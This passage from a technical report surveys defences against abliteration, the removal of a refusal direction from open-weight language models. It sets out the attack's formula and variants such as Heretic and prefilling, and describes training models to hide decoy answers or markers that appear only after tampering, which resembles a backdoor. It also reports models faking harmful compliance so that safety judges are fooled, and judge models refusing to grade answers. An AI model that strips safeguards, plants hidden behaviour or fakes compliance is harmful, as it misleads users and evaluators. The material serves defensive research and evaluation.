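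The evidence for AMRA is weaker. Truong reports a refusal score, which is higher when the model leans more towards refusing, rather than the share of requests refused. The undefended Llama-3-8B scored 10.0 before abliteration and 5.7 after it, while the defended version scored 7.8 after it. On Gemma-2-9B, the defence raised the score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the intact model's 7.1. It also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. Truong also lists the share of harmful requests answered, but these results probably describe the models before abliteration, because the undefended Gemma's figure is only 2%.

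AMRA appears in the files as low-rank changes to many matrices. For Llama-3-8B, Truong used a search to choose rank 1 for the writing matrices and rank 8 for the reading matrices, in layers 9 to 31. For Gemma-2-9B, the ranks were 4 and 16. Arditi and colleagues' edit doesn't change the reading matrices, so systematic changes there suggest that the model was changed in some other way, possibly in addition to abliteration.

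### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a study from J.P. Morgan, object that the methods which train refusal to survive still leave a usable difference for the attacker to estimate. Their defence tries to shrink the difference itself. For each layer, they project the activations onto the refusal direction and calculate

d = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

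If the means are 6 apart and each variance is 1, d is 36/2, or 18. If training brings the means to 1 apart and the variances stay the same, d falls to 0.5. Because the formula divides by the variances, the model can't lower d just by making all its activations smaller.

At each training step, INSEP selects the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart, recalculates the direction, and adjusts the model to bring those prompts closer together. A model could meet this goal by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so INSEP also trains it to reproduce the original model's refusals and ordinary answers. If both parts of the training succeed, refusal must depend on some feature of the activations that remains after the estimated direction is removed.

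The trained change is a rank-32 adapter on the output matrices of the attention and neuron blocks. If a publisher merged the adapter into the weights, the release would differ from its original by up to rank 32 in the same two kinds of matrix that abliteration tools edit. An investigator could easily mistake this difference for the work of a tool that removes several directions.

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these defences so far, training seven defences into eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tested each abliteration defence on at most five models and against at most one form of abliteration. This comparison attacked each defended model in five ways. Four of the attacks, including Heretic, edit the weights. The fifth, prefilling, forces the model to begin its reply with words of agreement. A classifier scored the harm in the replies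 from 0 to 1.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why a defence should be judged on more than harm. The overall score combines average harm under the five attacks with reply quality, needless refusals and retained knowledge.

| Defence | Harm after standard abliteration | Harm after Heretic | Coherent replies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.86 |
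| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% | 0.61 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 | 99% | 0.55 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 87% | 0.52 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99% | 0.46 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.29 |

AMRA has the lowest harm under both attacks, so it would rank first on a test that counted only harmful answers, but almost half of its replies are incoherent. INSEP averaged an overall score of 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for Circuit Breakers and 0.47 for the undefended models. Every defence except INSEP scored lower than no defence on at least one model.

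INSEP's lead should be discounted somewhat because its designers also designed the comparison. They ran the rival defences at their published default settings, whereas Truong had tuned AMRA separately for each model. They also trained INSEP to withstand prefilling, and none of the rivals had been trained for that in the same way. The attacks estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap with INSEP's training prompts, though Brugere and colleagues report that INSEP also held up when the attacker used unrelated prompts. Tuning the rivals narrowed the gap on Qwen2.5-7B, but the best tuned rival scored 0.763, while INSEP scored 0.776 even on its worst attack. The comparison leaves out extended refusal and DeepRefusal, and DDO appeared too late to be included.

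The same defence can also perform very differently on different models. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content, gave no protection against standard abliteration on Qwen2.5-7B. Muhamed and colleagues found that attacks on models defended with it succeeded 1.1% of the time on Llama-3-8B but 77.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B. An investigator therefore can't judge how well a particular checkpoint will resist attack just by knowing which defence the publisher used.

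### Safety built in from pretraining

The defences so far all modify a finished chat model. A developer can also control the pretraining data. Reducing the amount of hazardous material in that data might leave the model with less to reveal once its refusals are gone. Kuo and colleagues expect that robust safety for open weights will require removing harmful knowledge, because a model that has the knowledge but refuses to reveal it remains open to simple attacks.

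*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested a public series of small models built along these lines. The Safety Pretraining project trained versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. One version used unfiltered text, and another used only text that classifiers had rated safe. Further versions added unsafe passages rewritten as educational material, tags marking harmful content, or example refusals, and the last version combined all of these.

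Agnihotri and colleagues gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with and without the edit. They made the edit by removing the refusal direction from the activations while the model ran, leaving the files unchanged. ChatGPT-5 classified the replies, and its labels correlated closely with those of two human raters on a small sample. Filtering alone did not preserve refusal. Before the edit, the version with filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but the edit removed many of those refusals. The full combination still refused most of the harmful prompts after the edit.

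Agnihotri and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Their undefended Qwen3 model lost no refusals under the same edit, yet in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments the standard attack made an undefended Qwen3-8B comply with 90.7% of harmful requests. Agnihotri and colleagues' edit may therefore have been ineffective on some models. Their study also counted refusals without testing what the models knew. It would count a filtered model as a failure if the model agreed to help but had nothing useful to offer, even though its developer may have wanted that outcome.

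Filtered pretraining shapes the whole model from the start rather than making a compact change to its weights. There is therefore no otherwise identical, undefended parent model whose weights could be subtracted. The unfiltered model in the series was trained separately on different data, and its weights would probably differ from those of the filtered models throughout.

### Which defended checkpoints are public

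Research groups made the public checkpoints that these studies used. They include the Safety Pretraining series and six hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Muhamed and colleagues compared, as released, with DDO. Attack success on the undefended model was 85.1% under the standard attack and 88.7% under Heretic.

| Public Llama-3-8B-Instruct checkpoint | Standard attack | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
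| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| Triplet-Adv | 7.7% | 30.0%, with damaged replies |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.0%, with damaged replies |

Researchers refer to defended checkpoints by their training method, so an investigator who searches for "defended" or "abliteration-resistant" could miss them. Brugere and colleagues class ReFAT as a defence designed specifically against abliteration, and Circuit Breakers and LAT as broader safety training that may happen to resist it. A defence's purpose is a poor guide to how well it works. ReFAT holds up well against the standard attack, but after Heretic it complies almost as often as an ordinary abliterated rebuild. If someone uploaded that edited model, it would behave like a rebuild of an undefended model even though its parent was defended.

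For the newer defences, published methods are easier to find than defended models. Muhamed and colleagues have published the code for DDO, and Xie and colleagues have published the code for DeepRefusal, so anyone can apply either to an open model and upload the result. Brugere and colleagues say they are not releasing any INSEP checkpoints. Truong intends developers to apply AMRA before they first publish a model, because these defences, too, give no protection once the undefended original is public. The six hardened copies of Meta's Llama-3 are therefore useful for research but do little to stop someone who wants an unrestricted version.

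Only the original developer can avoid this problem, by defending a model before anyone else has a copy. No major developer appears to have documented a defence against abliteration in an open-weight release. The experiments use models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and others, but in each case the researchers added the defence themselves.

Some undefended releases are harder to abliterate than others. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer ones were not always more resistant. The outcome depended on the pair, the method and the limits placed on the edit. A file that keeps refusing after someone has tried to abliterate it may therefore come from a defended release or from an undefended one on which the tool worked badly.

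## Releases trained to answer wrongly once refusal is removed

The defences described so far, including DDO, the decoy-direction method of Muhamed and colleagues, try to keep a model refusing after someone has edited it. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, designed the Fool's Gold method on the assumption that the edit will succeed. A model defended with this method stops refusing when someone abliterates it, but many of the answers it then gives to hazardous requests are decoy answers, which are fluent and confident but contain an error serious enough to make the procedure fail.

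Some of the model's answers can still be correct. But following a chemical or biological procedure takes time and money, so a source is much less useful to an attacker if it is often wrong and its wrong answers look the same as its correct ones.

In one published example, an attacked model explained how to make methamphetamine from aspirin, baking soda and cola. Russinovich chose this example because it is safe to print. Typical decoys are harder to spot because the only error may be in a quantity, temperature or time.

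### Deception as a security measure

Security engineers have used decoys for decades, such as honeypots, which are fake computers or accounts set up to attract intruders. Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied the idea to stolen password files. For each user, their system stores scrambled versions of, say, 20 passwords, and a separate server records which one is real. If the false passwords are as plausible as the real one, a thief who unscrambles all 20 has a 5% chance of picking correctly, and logging in with a false one sets off an alarm.

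Others have already used deception to protect language models while they run. *HoneyTrap* (2026), for instance, describes a group of AI agents that mislead people who try to talk a model out of its refusals. A company can run such a system around a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Russinovich therefore trains the deception into the weights.

A decoy answer can only mislead the person who reads it. Unlike a honeyword, it cannot raise an alarm, because a downloaded model sends no data back to its publisher.

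### Training under a simulated attack

The training has to produce a single model that, as released, refuses hazardous requests and, after abliteration, answers them wrongly.

To build the training examples, Russinovich abliterated each original model and collected the edited model's answers to hazardous requests that the original had consistently refused. The edited model then rewrote each answer as a decoy with one critical error, keeping the format and confident tone. Automated checks sent back rewrites if the error was missing, other important details had changed, or the wording gave the decoy away. Because the model writes its own decoys, they stay close to how it would normally answer.

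The next step is to simulate the attack during training. If r is the refusal direction, abliteration changes the output of a weight matrix W for any input x from Wx to

Wx − r(rᵀWx)

The training program can therefore reproduce the edit's effect by subtracting the refusal component from each output as the model runs, which lets it switch the simulated attack on and off without changing any weights. It recalculates the refusal direction, r, every 100 steps because the direction may move as the model learns.

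The first stage lasts 300 steps and minimises the sum

L = L_decoy + L_refusal + 2 L_drift

The program calculates L_decoy with the simulated attack switched on. This term falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the decoys. The program calculates the other two terms with the attack switched off. L_refusal falls as the model becomes more likely to repeat the original's refusals, and L_drift measures how far its word probabilities on harmless requests have moved from the original's. Training adjusts the same weights to reduce all three terms, so it can keep them all low only if the model behaves differently with the attack on and off.

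After this stage, only about 20 to 40% of the attacked model's answers have fatal flaws. The model still has its knowledge and can combine it into new, correct answers. In the second stage, Russinovich attacks the current version, draws 16 answers to each training request and has a judge model grade them. Direct preference optimization then pairs a fatally flawed answer with a usable one to the same request and makes the flawed one relatively more likely. There are up to eight rounds of 550 steps each. Training stops early if the share of flawed answers stops rising or if the published model becomes noticeably less helpful on harmless requests.

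Neither stage is enough on its own. When Russinovich skipped the first stage, about 5% of the answers had fatal flaws, close to the undefended baseline in that test. At first, the second stage also inadvertently reinforced decoys with recognisable wording, which an attacker could have learned to spot. Filtering the training examples reduced these decoys to 1.7% of answers.

### The marker experiment

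Russinovich tested whether the simulated attack is what ties the new behaviour to the edited state. For this test, he trained Qwen3-14B to begin its replies to certain prompts with a harmless fixed marker instead of giving wrong answers. Some copies learned the marker with the simulated attack switched on, and others with it switched off. Both groups had the same constraints on refusals and harmless answers. Each group had three training runs, and each run was tested on 101 prompts that were not used in training.

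| How the model learned the marker | Marker before abliteration | Marker after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| With the simulated attack on | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| With the simulated attack off | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The figures are average probabilities that a reply begins with the marker. Nearly all of the 0.55% comes from one run, which reached 1.64%, while the other two stayed below 0.01%.

An earlier version of the experiment, which used "ABLITERATED!" as the marker, tested the constraints. Before any editing, copies trained with neither constraint produced the marker on all 64 training prompts, while copies trained with one or both never produced it. The constraints therefore help keep the behaviour hidden in the published model, and the simulated attack makes it appear after the edit.

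This is strong evidence that a publisher can build a behaviour into a model and keep it almost invisible until someone abliterates the model. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and a fixed phrase is much easier to learn than a plausible mistake, so only the main experiments can show whether decoy answers work.

### Results on eight models

Russinovich trained the defence into eight models from five families and then abliterated each one afresh. An attack counted only if it reduced refusals to 20% or less and left the model in reasonable condition and giving real answers. Without this rule, damage from a clumsy edit could be mistaken for an effect of the defence. GPT-4.1 judged four answers to each hazardous request in a set not used in training.

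| Model | Fatal flaws after attack, defended | Fatal flaws after attack, undefended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 18.6% | 71.3 |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% | 83.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.4% | 6.9% | 58.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7% | 6.4% | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1% | 9.8% | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 13.0% | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2% | 13.6% | 6.6 |

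Seven models met the targets Russinovich had set in advance, with gains of 27 to 84 points over the attacked undefended versions. Qwen3.5-9B missed the target of at least 40%. The version tested had been through only the first stage of training. A publisher would therefore have to test the defence on each new model.

Russinovich also used the requests behind these figures to choose which version of each model to keep, which could have inflated the results. On requests held back from that choice, most models scored within five points of their figures in the table. The main exception was gpt-oss-20b, where the difference between the defended and undefended versions fell from 27.4 points to 13.5.

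The published versions behaved much like their originals. GLM-4.5-Air refused 91% of harmful requests, two points less than the original, and the other models refused almost all of them. No model lost more than one point on a test of school mathematics. On harmless requests, the models became slightly more likely to deny users what they wanted. The increase was at most 9 points, within the limit of 10, but the margin of error for Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B extended past that limit.

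The table depends on GPT-4.1's verdicts. The expert who rechecked a sample of them confirmed 85.7% of the answers that GPT-4.1 had called fatally flawed and found fatal flaws in 40.4% of those it had passed. If these rates held for every model, a share p reported by GPT-4.1 would correspond to a true share of

0.857p + 0.404(1 − p) = 0.404 + 0.453p

Any difference between two reported shares would then shrink to about 45% of its size. For the attacked Qwen3-14B, the defended version's share would fall from 89.9% to about 81% and the undefended version's would rise from 18.6% to about 49%, reducing the gain from 71 points to 32. Most of that reduction comes from the undefended version, because GPT-4.1 had missed many of the errors in ordinary abliterated models.

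The correction is rough. One expert reviewed 140 different answers and could not reach a verdict on 39. GPT-4.1 missed flaws much more often in undefended models' answers than in defended models' answers, so applying the same correction to both is questionable. In a separate comparison of paired answers from Qwen3-14B, only the defended model's answer was flawed in 22 pairs, and only the undefended model's in 6. The result was no longer statistically significant when Russinovich counted only the first-seen cases.

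A second judge model, GPT-5.5, confirmed 92% of the fatal verdicts it re-examined, but it comes from the same company as GPT-4.1. Russinovich also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus models, but they refused to judge so many of the answers that they could not serve as a check. The evidence supports a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

### Why a compliance score hides the effect

Researchers usually report how often an attacked model complies with harmful requests. The defence appears to do nothing on that measure. Russinovich notes that a compliance classifier would rate attacks on the defended models as almost 100% successful.

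More detailed scores can miss the effect too, making a defended model look about as dangerous as an undefended one. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests with an automated grader that rates how useful each answer appears. On 50 of its requests about illegal goods and services, the attacked Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it, but the share of fatally flawed answers was 91% with the defence and 32% without.

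Qwen3.5-27B scored higher with the defence (0.89) than without it (0.78), although 57% of the defended model's answers were fatally flawed, compared with 16% of the undefended model's. Someone who used this score to pick an abliterated model would choose the less reliable one.

Another benchmark, FORTRESS, checks whether an answer covers the points on a list written by experts. Russinovich put false details into 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost any credit. Such a test can show that a model is willing to discuss a subject, but it gives little evidence of whether the answer would work.

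Adding quality measures, such as the coherence and directness scores that Brugere and colleagues used, might not help, because a decoy answer is coherent and direct and would probably still look like a successful attack. *HoneyTrap* reports a similar problem with keyword matching, which missed subtly misleading answers that a language-model judge detected.

The Combating Terrorism Center article recommends testing how well models resist abliteration before publishing their weights. If such a test counted only refusals, a release trained to give decoy answers would fail it, even if the answers were mostly useless to an attacker.

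Models that nobody has trained to give decoys can also answer wrongly. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) covers more than 80 models. In one experiment, the researchers gave the models harmful requests and explicitly let them refuse, comply or fake compliance. Many faked it. QwQ-32B, for example, gave instructions involving chemicals that do not exist. Even closely related models differed, and the researchers found no clear cause.

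In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They scored these fakes with eight widely used judges, including StrongREJECT. Every judge mistook fakes for real harmful answers, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

Confident wrong answers from an abliterated model have at least three possible explanations. Its publisher may have trained it to give decoys, it may have an unintended tendency to fake answers, or it may lack the knowledge to answer correctly.

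Activations may contain more information than the answers do. *Strategic Dishonesty* reports that simple classifiers trained on models' activations separated deliberate errors from correct answers. Russinovich found that a similar classifier could distinguish flawed from sound answers in the attacked Qwen3-14B. It needed software that records activations and examples that a judge had already labelled, and most people who download a repack have neither.

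### Where the defence is weak

The defence leaves a model's hazardous knowledge in place, and a determined attacker can recover part of it, though how much depends on the model. In Russinovich's tests, one defended model produced complete, correct procedures for a small minority of requests, and another did so for most. An attacker may therefore still be able to get correct answers from a model that gives mostly wrong ones.

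The defence is also weaker against attackers who have another source of correct hazardous information, because they can use it to check or correct the model's answers. Russinovich mainly considers attackers who have no such source. In one experiment, outside material removed much of the defence's effect. Decoys are likely to mislead novices more than experts, who may recognise the mistakes.

Decoys also don't prevent someone from getting harmful answers out of the published model through clever prompting, because Russinovich designed them to stay inactive in that model. When prompts got past the refusals of the defended Qwen3-14B, 18.6% of its answers had fatal flaws, about the same as the original model's 20%. An investigator therefore can't use such prompts to tell whether a release would produce decoys after abliteration.

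The errors can spread beyond the subjects used in training. The training examples covered chemical and biological hazards, but the defended Qwen3-14B, once attacked, also gave wrong instructions for other harmful tasks. On those tasks, 41% of its answers were fatally flawed, compared with 8% for the undefended version. Its responses to requests for persuasive writing, which contain no procedure to falsify, changed little. A publisher might welcome this spread for harmful tasks, but it makes it harder to predict which answers a user can trust.

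### The assumption that no undefended copy is public

Fool's Gold works only if outsiders never get the undefended original. An attacker who has the original can abliterate it and ignore the defended release. Comparing the two could also reveal what the publisher changed. Russinovich therefore presents the method as a defence for a model's first release.

The experiments could not meet this condition because they used models that Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and Z.ai had already published. Russinovich treated these models as stand-ins for unreleased ones. Uploading the defended version of gemma-4-31B would protect nothing, because the original is still available.

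Nobody can recall the copies of open-weight models already in circulation, so a publisher could add decoy answers only to a new model. Even then, the benefit would be limited to what the new model does better than older ones, because an attacker can keep using an older model for anything it does well enough.

A publisher using the defence would also have to keep the undefended version from leaking. It would probably need to withhold the pretrained version too, which may contain much of the same hazardous knowledge without the decoys. Many publishers release both the pretrained and chat versions, so withholding one would be a change for them.

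The method stores its changes in rank-32 adapters, which the publisher merges into matrices in the model's middle layers. To look for these changes, an investigator would need to compare the release with the undefended original, which a publisher relying on the defence would keep private.

The comparison could still expose decoys that a third party has added to a public model. Russinovich's policy is to publish the training code but withhold the decoy examples and checkpoints. Training took about 30 hours for gemma-4-31B. Someone with suitable examples and enough computing power could apply the method to a public model and upload the result under any name, including "ModelX-abliterated". That upload might therefore contain decoys even if the official ModelX has no decoy defence.

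### Secrecy and disclosure

A publisher might want to keep a decoy defence secret, since an attacker who trusts the answers is more likely to act on a false one. But the secret is hard to keep once researchers start studying the model, so a defence that many people can download should still have some value after it becomes known.

Juels and Rivest designed honeywords, false passwords stored alongside each user's real one, to limit the damage from a leak. A separate server holds no passwords, only a record of which entry is real for each user. If that record leaks, security is at worst what it was before the false passwords were added. A notice about decoy answers would reveal less than that record, because attackers would learn that some answers are false but not which ones. They would still have to check every important detail. Russinovich assumed in several tests that the attacker knew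 about the defence, and many of the answers remained wrong.

Evidence from software security also suggests that deception can work even when the target has been warned. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, which plants false signs of vulnerabilities in program code to waste the effort of AI agents looking for real ones. An agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash, told that the code might contain decoys, still confirmed 37.2% fewer real vulnerabilities than an agent that got the same warning but worked on code without decoys. About 30% of the text it generated dealt with the decoys.

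The warning alone also led the agent to find fewer vulnerabilities in code without decoys. If something similar happened with language models, public knowledge of decoy defences might make attackers trust ordinary abliterated rebuilds less. This is only an analogy, because the experiment concerned one agent searching code, and the effort needed to check a chemical procedure is very different from that needed to check code.

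The main argument for disclosure concerns people who mean no harm, such as someone who uses an abliterated model to avoid needless refusals. They might not know that the original publisher trained the model to give false answers once refusal is removed. The uploader might not know either.

Russinovich tested for this harm with a benchmark of ordinary laboratory protocols. After abliteration, the defended models gave the correct value about 3 percentage points less often on average than their undefended counterparts. The defended gpt-oss-20b gave correct values almost 10 points less often and specific wrong values 6 points more often. Even before abliteration, it gave specific wrong values about 5 points more often, so a laboratory using the official release could also be affected. Two of the seven models tested showed no difference from their undefended counterparts, either before or after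 abliteration.

Some false answers may also be more dangerous than the correct ones. A procedure that fails can still injure somebody. Russinovich audited 448 answers for errors that might increase the hazard, and found them in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs and 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. The rate was 8.8% among the 1,408 decoys written for training. Only Qwen3.5-122B had such examples screened out during training, and Russinovich concludes that safe use would require stronger, independent supervision of the decoys' content.

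Undisclosed decoys would also cause trouble for security teams. A model that behaves normally until a hidden condition is met resembles one with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that somebody has concealed in it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. A scanner that looks for trigger words might miss decoys, because a change to the weights triggers them. A team that did find them could not easily tell a publisher's defence from sabotage. Russinovich warns that others could use the same method to plant misleading behaviour.

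On this evidence, disclosure seems better than secrecy. Attackers who are told about the false answers must still do most of the work of finding them, while secrecy exposes other people to false answers they had no reason to expect. Russinovich argues that any release would need a notice in its model card, the page that describes the model. It would also need a provenance signal, a mark of the model's origin that warns people using altered copies about confident falsehoods.

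Getting the warning to those users would be hard. A person who runs "ModelX-abliterated" from a local registry may never see ModelX's model card, and hundreds of the repositories 10a Labs collected could not be traced to any published model. A warning in a file's metadata could disappear when someone converts the file to another format.

The marker experiment suggests that a publisher could also train a model so that, once abliterated, it outputs a warning that it has been altered and its answers may be false. The warning would be copied along with the weights. Attackers would see it too, but they could not tell from it which answers were wrong. It is unclear whether a model could learn the warning and the decoys together, or whether the warning would survive further training by an uploader.

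### Whether anyone has shipped such a model

Russinovich has released no defended checkpoint, and no developer appears to have shipped a model with decoy answers as of early December 2026. Searching a new release's documentation only for the name Fool's Gold could miss the method, which Young, for instance, calls "decoy hardening".

A publisher could keep a decoy defence of this kind secret, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence against one in a new model than in an older model. Official releases published before the method existed are very unlikely to have one.

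## Checking the name, the model card and the file's identity

An investigator can learn a lot about a checkpoint before running it. The table lists seven checks, roughly from the quickest to the most conclusive. Uploaders supply most of this information, and usually nobody verifies it.

| Check | Who supplies the information | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Whoever registers it | Hugging Face, for organisations that go through its verification process |
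| Repository name | The uploader | Nobody |
| Model card | The uploader | Nobody |
| Declared parent and relation type | The uploader, though the site infers a missing relation type | Nobody |
| Commit history | The uploader's software; the site adds the repository's creation date | The site, for the creation date only |
| File hash | Anyone who has the file | Anyone who has the file |
| Signature | Whoever holds the signing key | Anyone who has the matching public key |

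### The account

In a repository name such as vendor/ModelX, the part before the slash is the account, and only one account can hold a given name at a time. The security company Protect AI describes impostors registering names that resemble well-known ones, and says that Hugging Face has a process for verifying organisations. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that more than 30% of Fortune 500 companies had verified accounts by March 2026. A verified account is good evidence of who published a model. Most people who abliterate or convert models are individuals, so the lack of verification reveals little about them.

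In May 2026, a fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face differed from the real one mainly in its account name. The real repository was openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026), and the fake was Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to the genuine documentation. The copy added an instruction to run a program, which on Windows installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

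Popularity is poor evidence that a repository is genuine. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had computer-generated names that followed one of two patterns.

HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical malicious program in six repositories from another account. One repository's name ended in "uncensored-gguf-v2", so the possible victims included people looking for a model without refusals. An investigator should read a repository's files before running any of them.

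Account names can also change hands. When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name, as Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks found in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). They registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still listed and uploaded test models under those names. Both catalogues deployed the test models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that fetch models by names a stranger could claim. Google has since begun scanning its catalogue daily for models whose accounts no longer exist.

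A transferred model is harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. If the former owner then deletes the old account and someone else registers the account name, requests for the old model name can fetch that person's files.

A repack's page shows its lineage by naming its parent. Accounts that post uncensored models can disappear, as Triangle104's did. If a new owner takes over a vanished account's name, the link to the parent could lead to a file unrelated to the one the redistributor converted.

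### The repository name

Model names contain more information than the names of most software packages, but little of it concerns safety. In *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), Jiang, Kim and colleagues surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and used GPT-4 to split 14,296 model names into their parts. About 85% of the names included the architecture, 32% the task, 12% the number of parameters and 11% the version. The users wanted names to convey how a model works and what it is for, and cared less about how it was made.

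A defence is part of how a model is made, so a vendor that followed these preferences would probably call a defended ModelX just "ModelX". The names date from August 2023, before Arditi and colleagues introduced abliteration, so they aren't evidence of how often uploaders mention it today.

Jiang and colleagues also asked how users would notice a wrong name. Of the 52 who answered, 69% said they read the model card or other metadata, 46% inspected the model itself and 21% looked for outside information. Reading the card means checking one of the uploader's claims against another. The researchers also built a program that inferred a model's type from its architecture with more than 90% accuracy. It could flag a file that belongs to a different model family from the one in its name, but it would not detect abliteration, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

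The short names in local registries can make it unclear which model a user will get. In early 2025, for example, Ollama users who requested "deepseek-r1" got, by default, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of the much larger R1. The registry can later attach the same name to a different file. Ollama displays an ID derived from a hash of the model's contents, and an investigator should record that ID as well as the name.

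### The model card and declared parent

Many repositories have no model card, and many cards don't identify a parent model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined about 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 36% had no card, and roughly another quarter had a card with no useful information about the model's origin. The remaining cards often named the original ancestor instead of the immediate parent. After a reading of 500 cards, the paper estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all the models.

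A year later, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, counted more than 1.5 million models, of which fewer than 30% specified a parent. The count includes many models that were not derived from another model, so the share of derived models with a missing parent may be lower.

When the parent field is empty, the card's text can still identify the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models whose parents were known, with the structured fields removed. A simple program listed every model identifier in each card's text. The list included the correct parent for 54.3% of the models, almost always as the first identifier mentioned. For the other 45.7%, the text did not give the parent's identifier.

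The configuration file may also contain a clue to the model's origin. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot. The file contains the name of another model, "microsoft/DialoGPT-small". Software can leave such a name behind when someone loads one model and saves another, and the uploader may forget to remove it. An uploader can also change the name, so it is a lead rather than proof.

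The relation type, which describes how the file came from its parent, is often missing too. Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the relation type entries were empty across 317,133 language models. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags, which increased the number of lineage chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. Such predictions are useful for studying the whole site, but an investigator should not treat one as a record of what happened to a particular file.

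Even a completed entry may not reveal an abliteration, because none of Hugging Face's relation types fits an abliterated rebuild well. The nearest is probably "fine-tune", so a rebuild and an ordinary fine-tune can have the same declared relation to ModelX.

Models that declare a false parent are harder to count than models that declare none, because somebody has to investigate each case by examining the models themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), whose paper *modelDNA* describes a tool that infers lineage from weights, point out that the declared parent is optional and unverified. They cite the Llama3-V project. In June 2024, outsiders showed that it had substantially copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

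A long model card may not mention a defence. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assessed 100 model cards and found that more than 90% described the architecture and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. None of it mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Developers may have used such training without reporting it, so the omission is evidence against a defence but does not rule one out.

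### The commit history

Hugging Face stores each model in Git, which records every change to the files as a "commit". The commit history can show whether the uploader replaced the weights after writing the card, in which case the card may describe a file that is no longer there. It can also help date the weights, which may show that they are older than a particular defence.

Hugging Face's creation dates are accurate except for its oldest models, which all have the same substitute date, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) gives the earliest date on the site as March 2, 2022. But a creation date applies to the repository, and its owner can add new weights years later. Git normally takes each commit's date from the uploader's computer, whose clock can be set to any date, and owners can rewrite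 the commit history.

Each commit has an ID calculated from its contents and the commits before it. Saraf and Balassiano recommend fetching a model by its commit ID because fetching by name alone returns whatever the repository contains at the time. An investigator who reports on "ModelX-abliterated" without giving a commit ID may be describing a different file from the one readers download.

### What a hash establishes

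A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, an investigator can safely assume they contain the same bytes.

Hugging Face displays the hash of each large file, and anyone can recalculate it after downloading. The investigator needs to compare it with a hash from the vendor's verified account or website, because the hash on an impostor's page will match the impostor's file. A model usually consists of several files, and the small ones matter too. For example, the chat template can contain a default system prompt, which affects how often the model refuses.

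If every weight file in "ModelX-abliterated" has the same hash as its counterpart in the vendor's ModelX, nobody has abliterated the weights since the vendor published them, despite the repository's name. The matching hashes can't show whether the vendor's release is defended or undefended.

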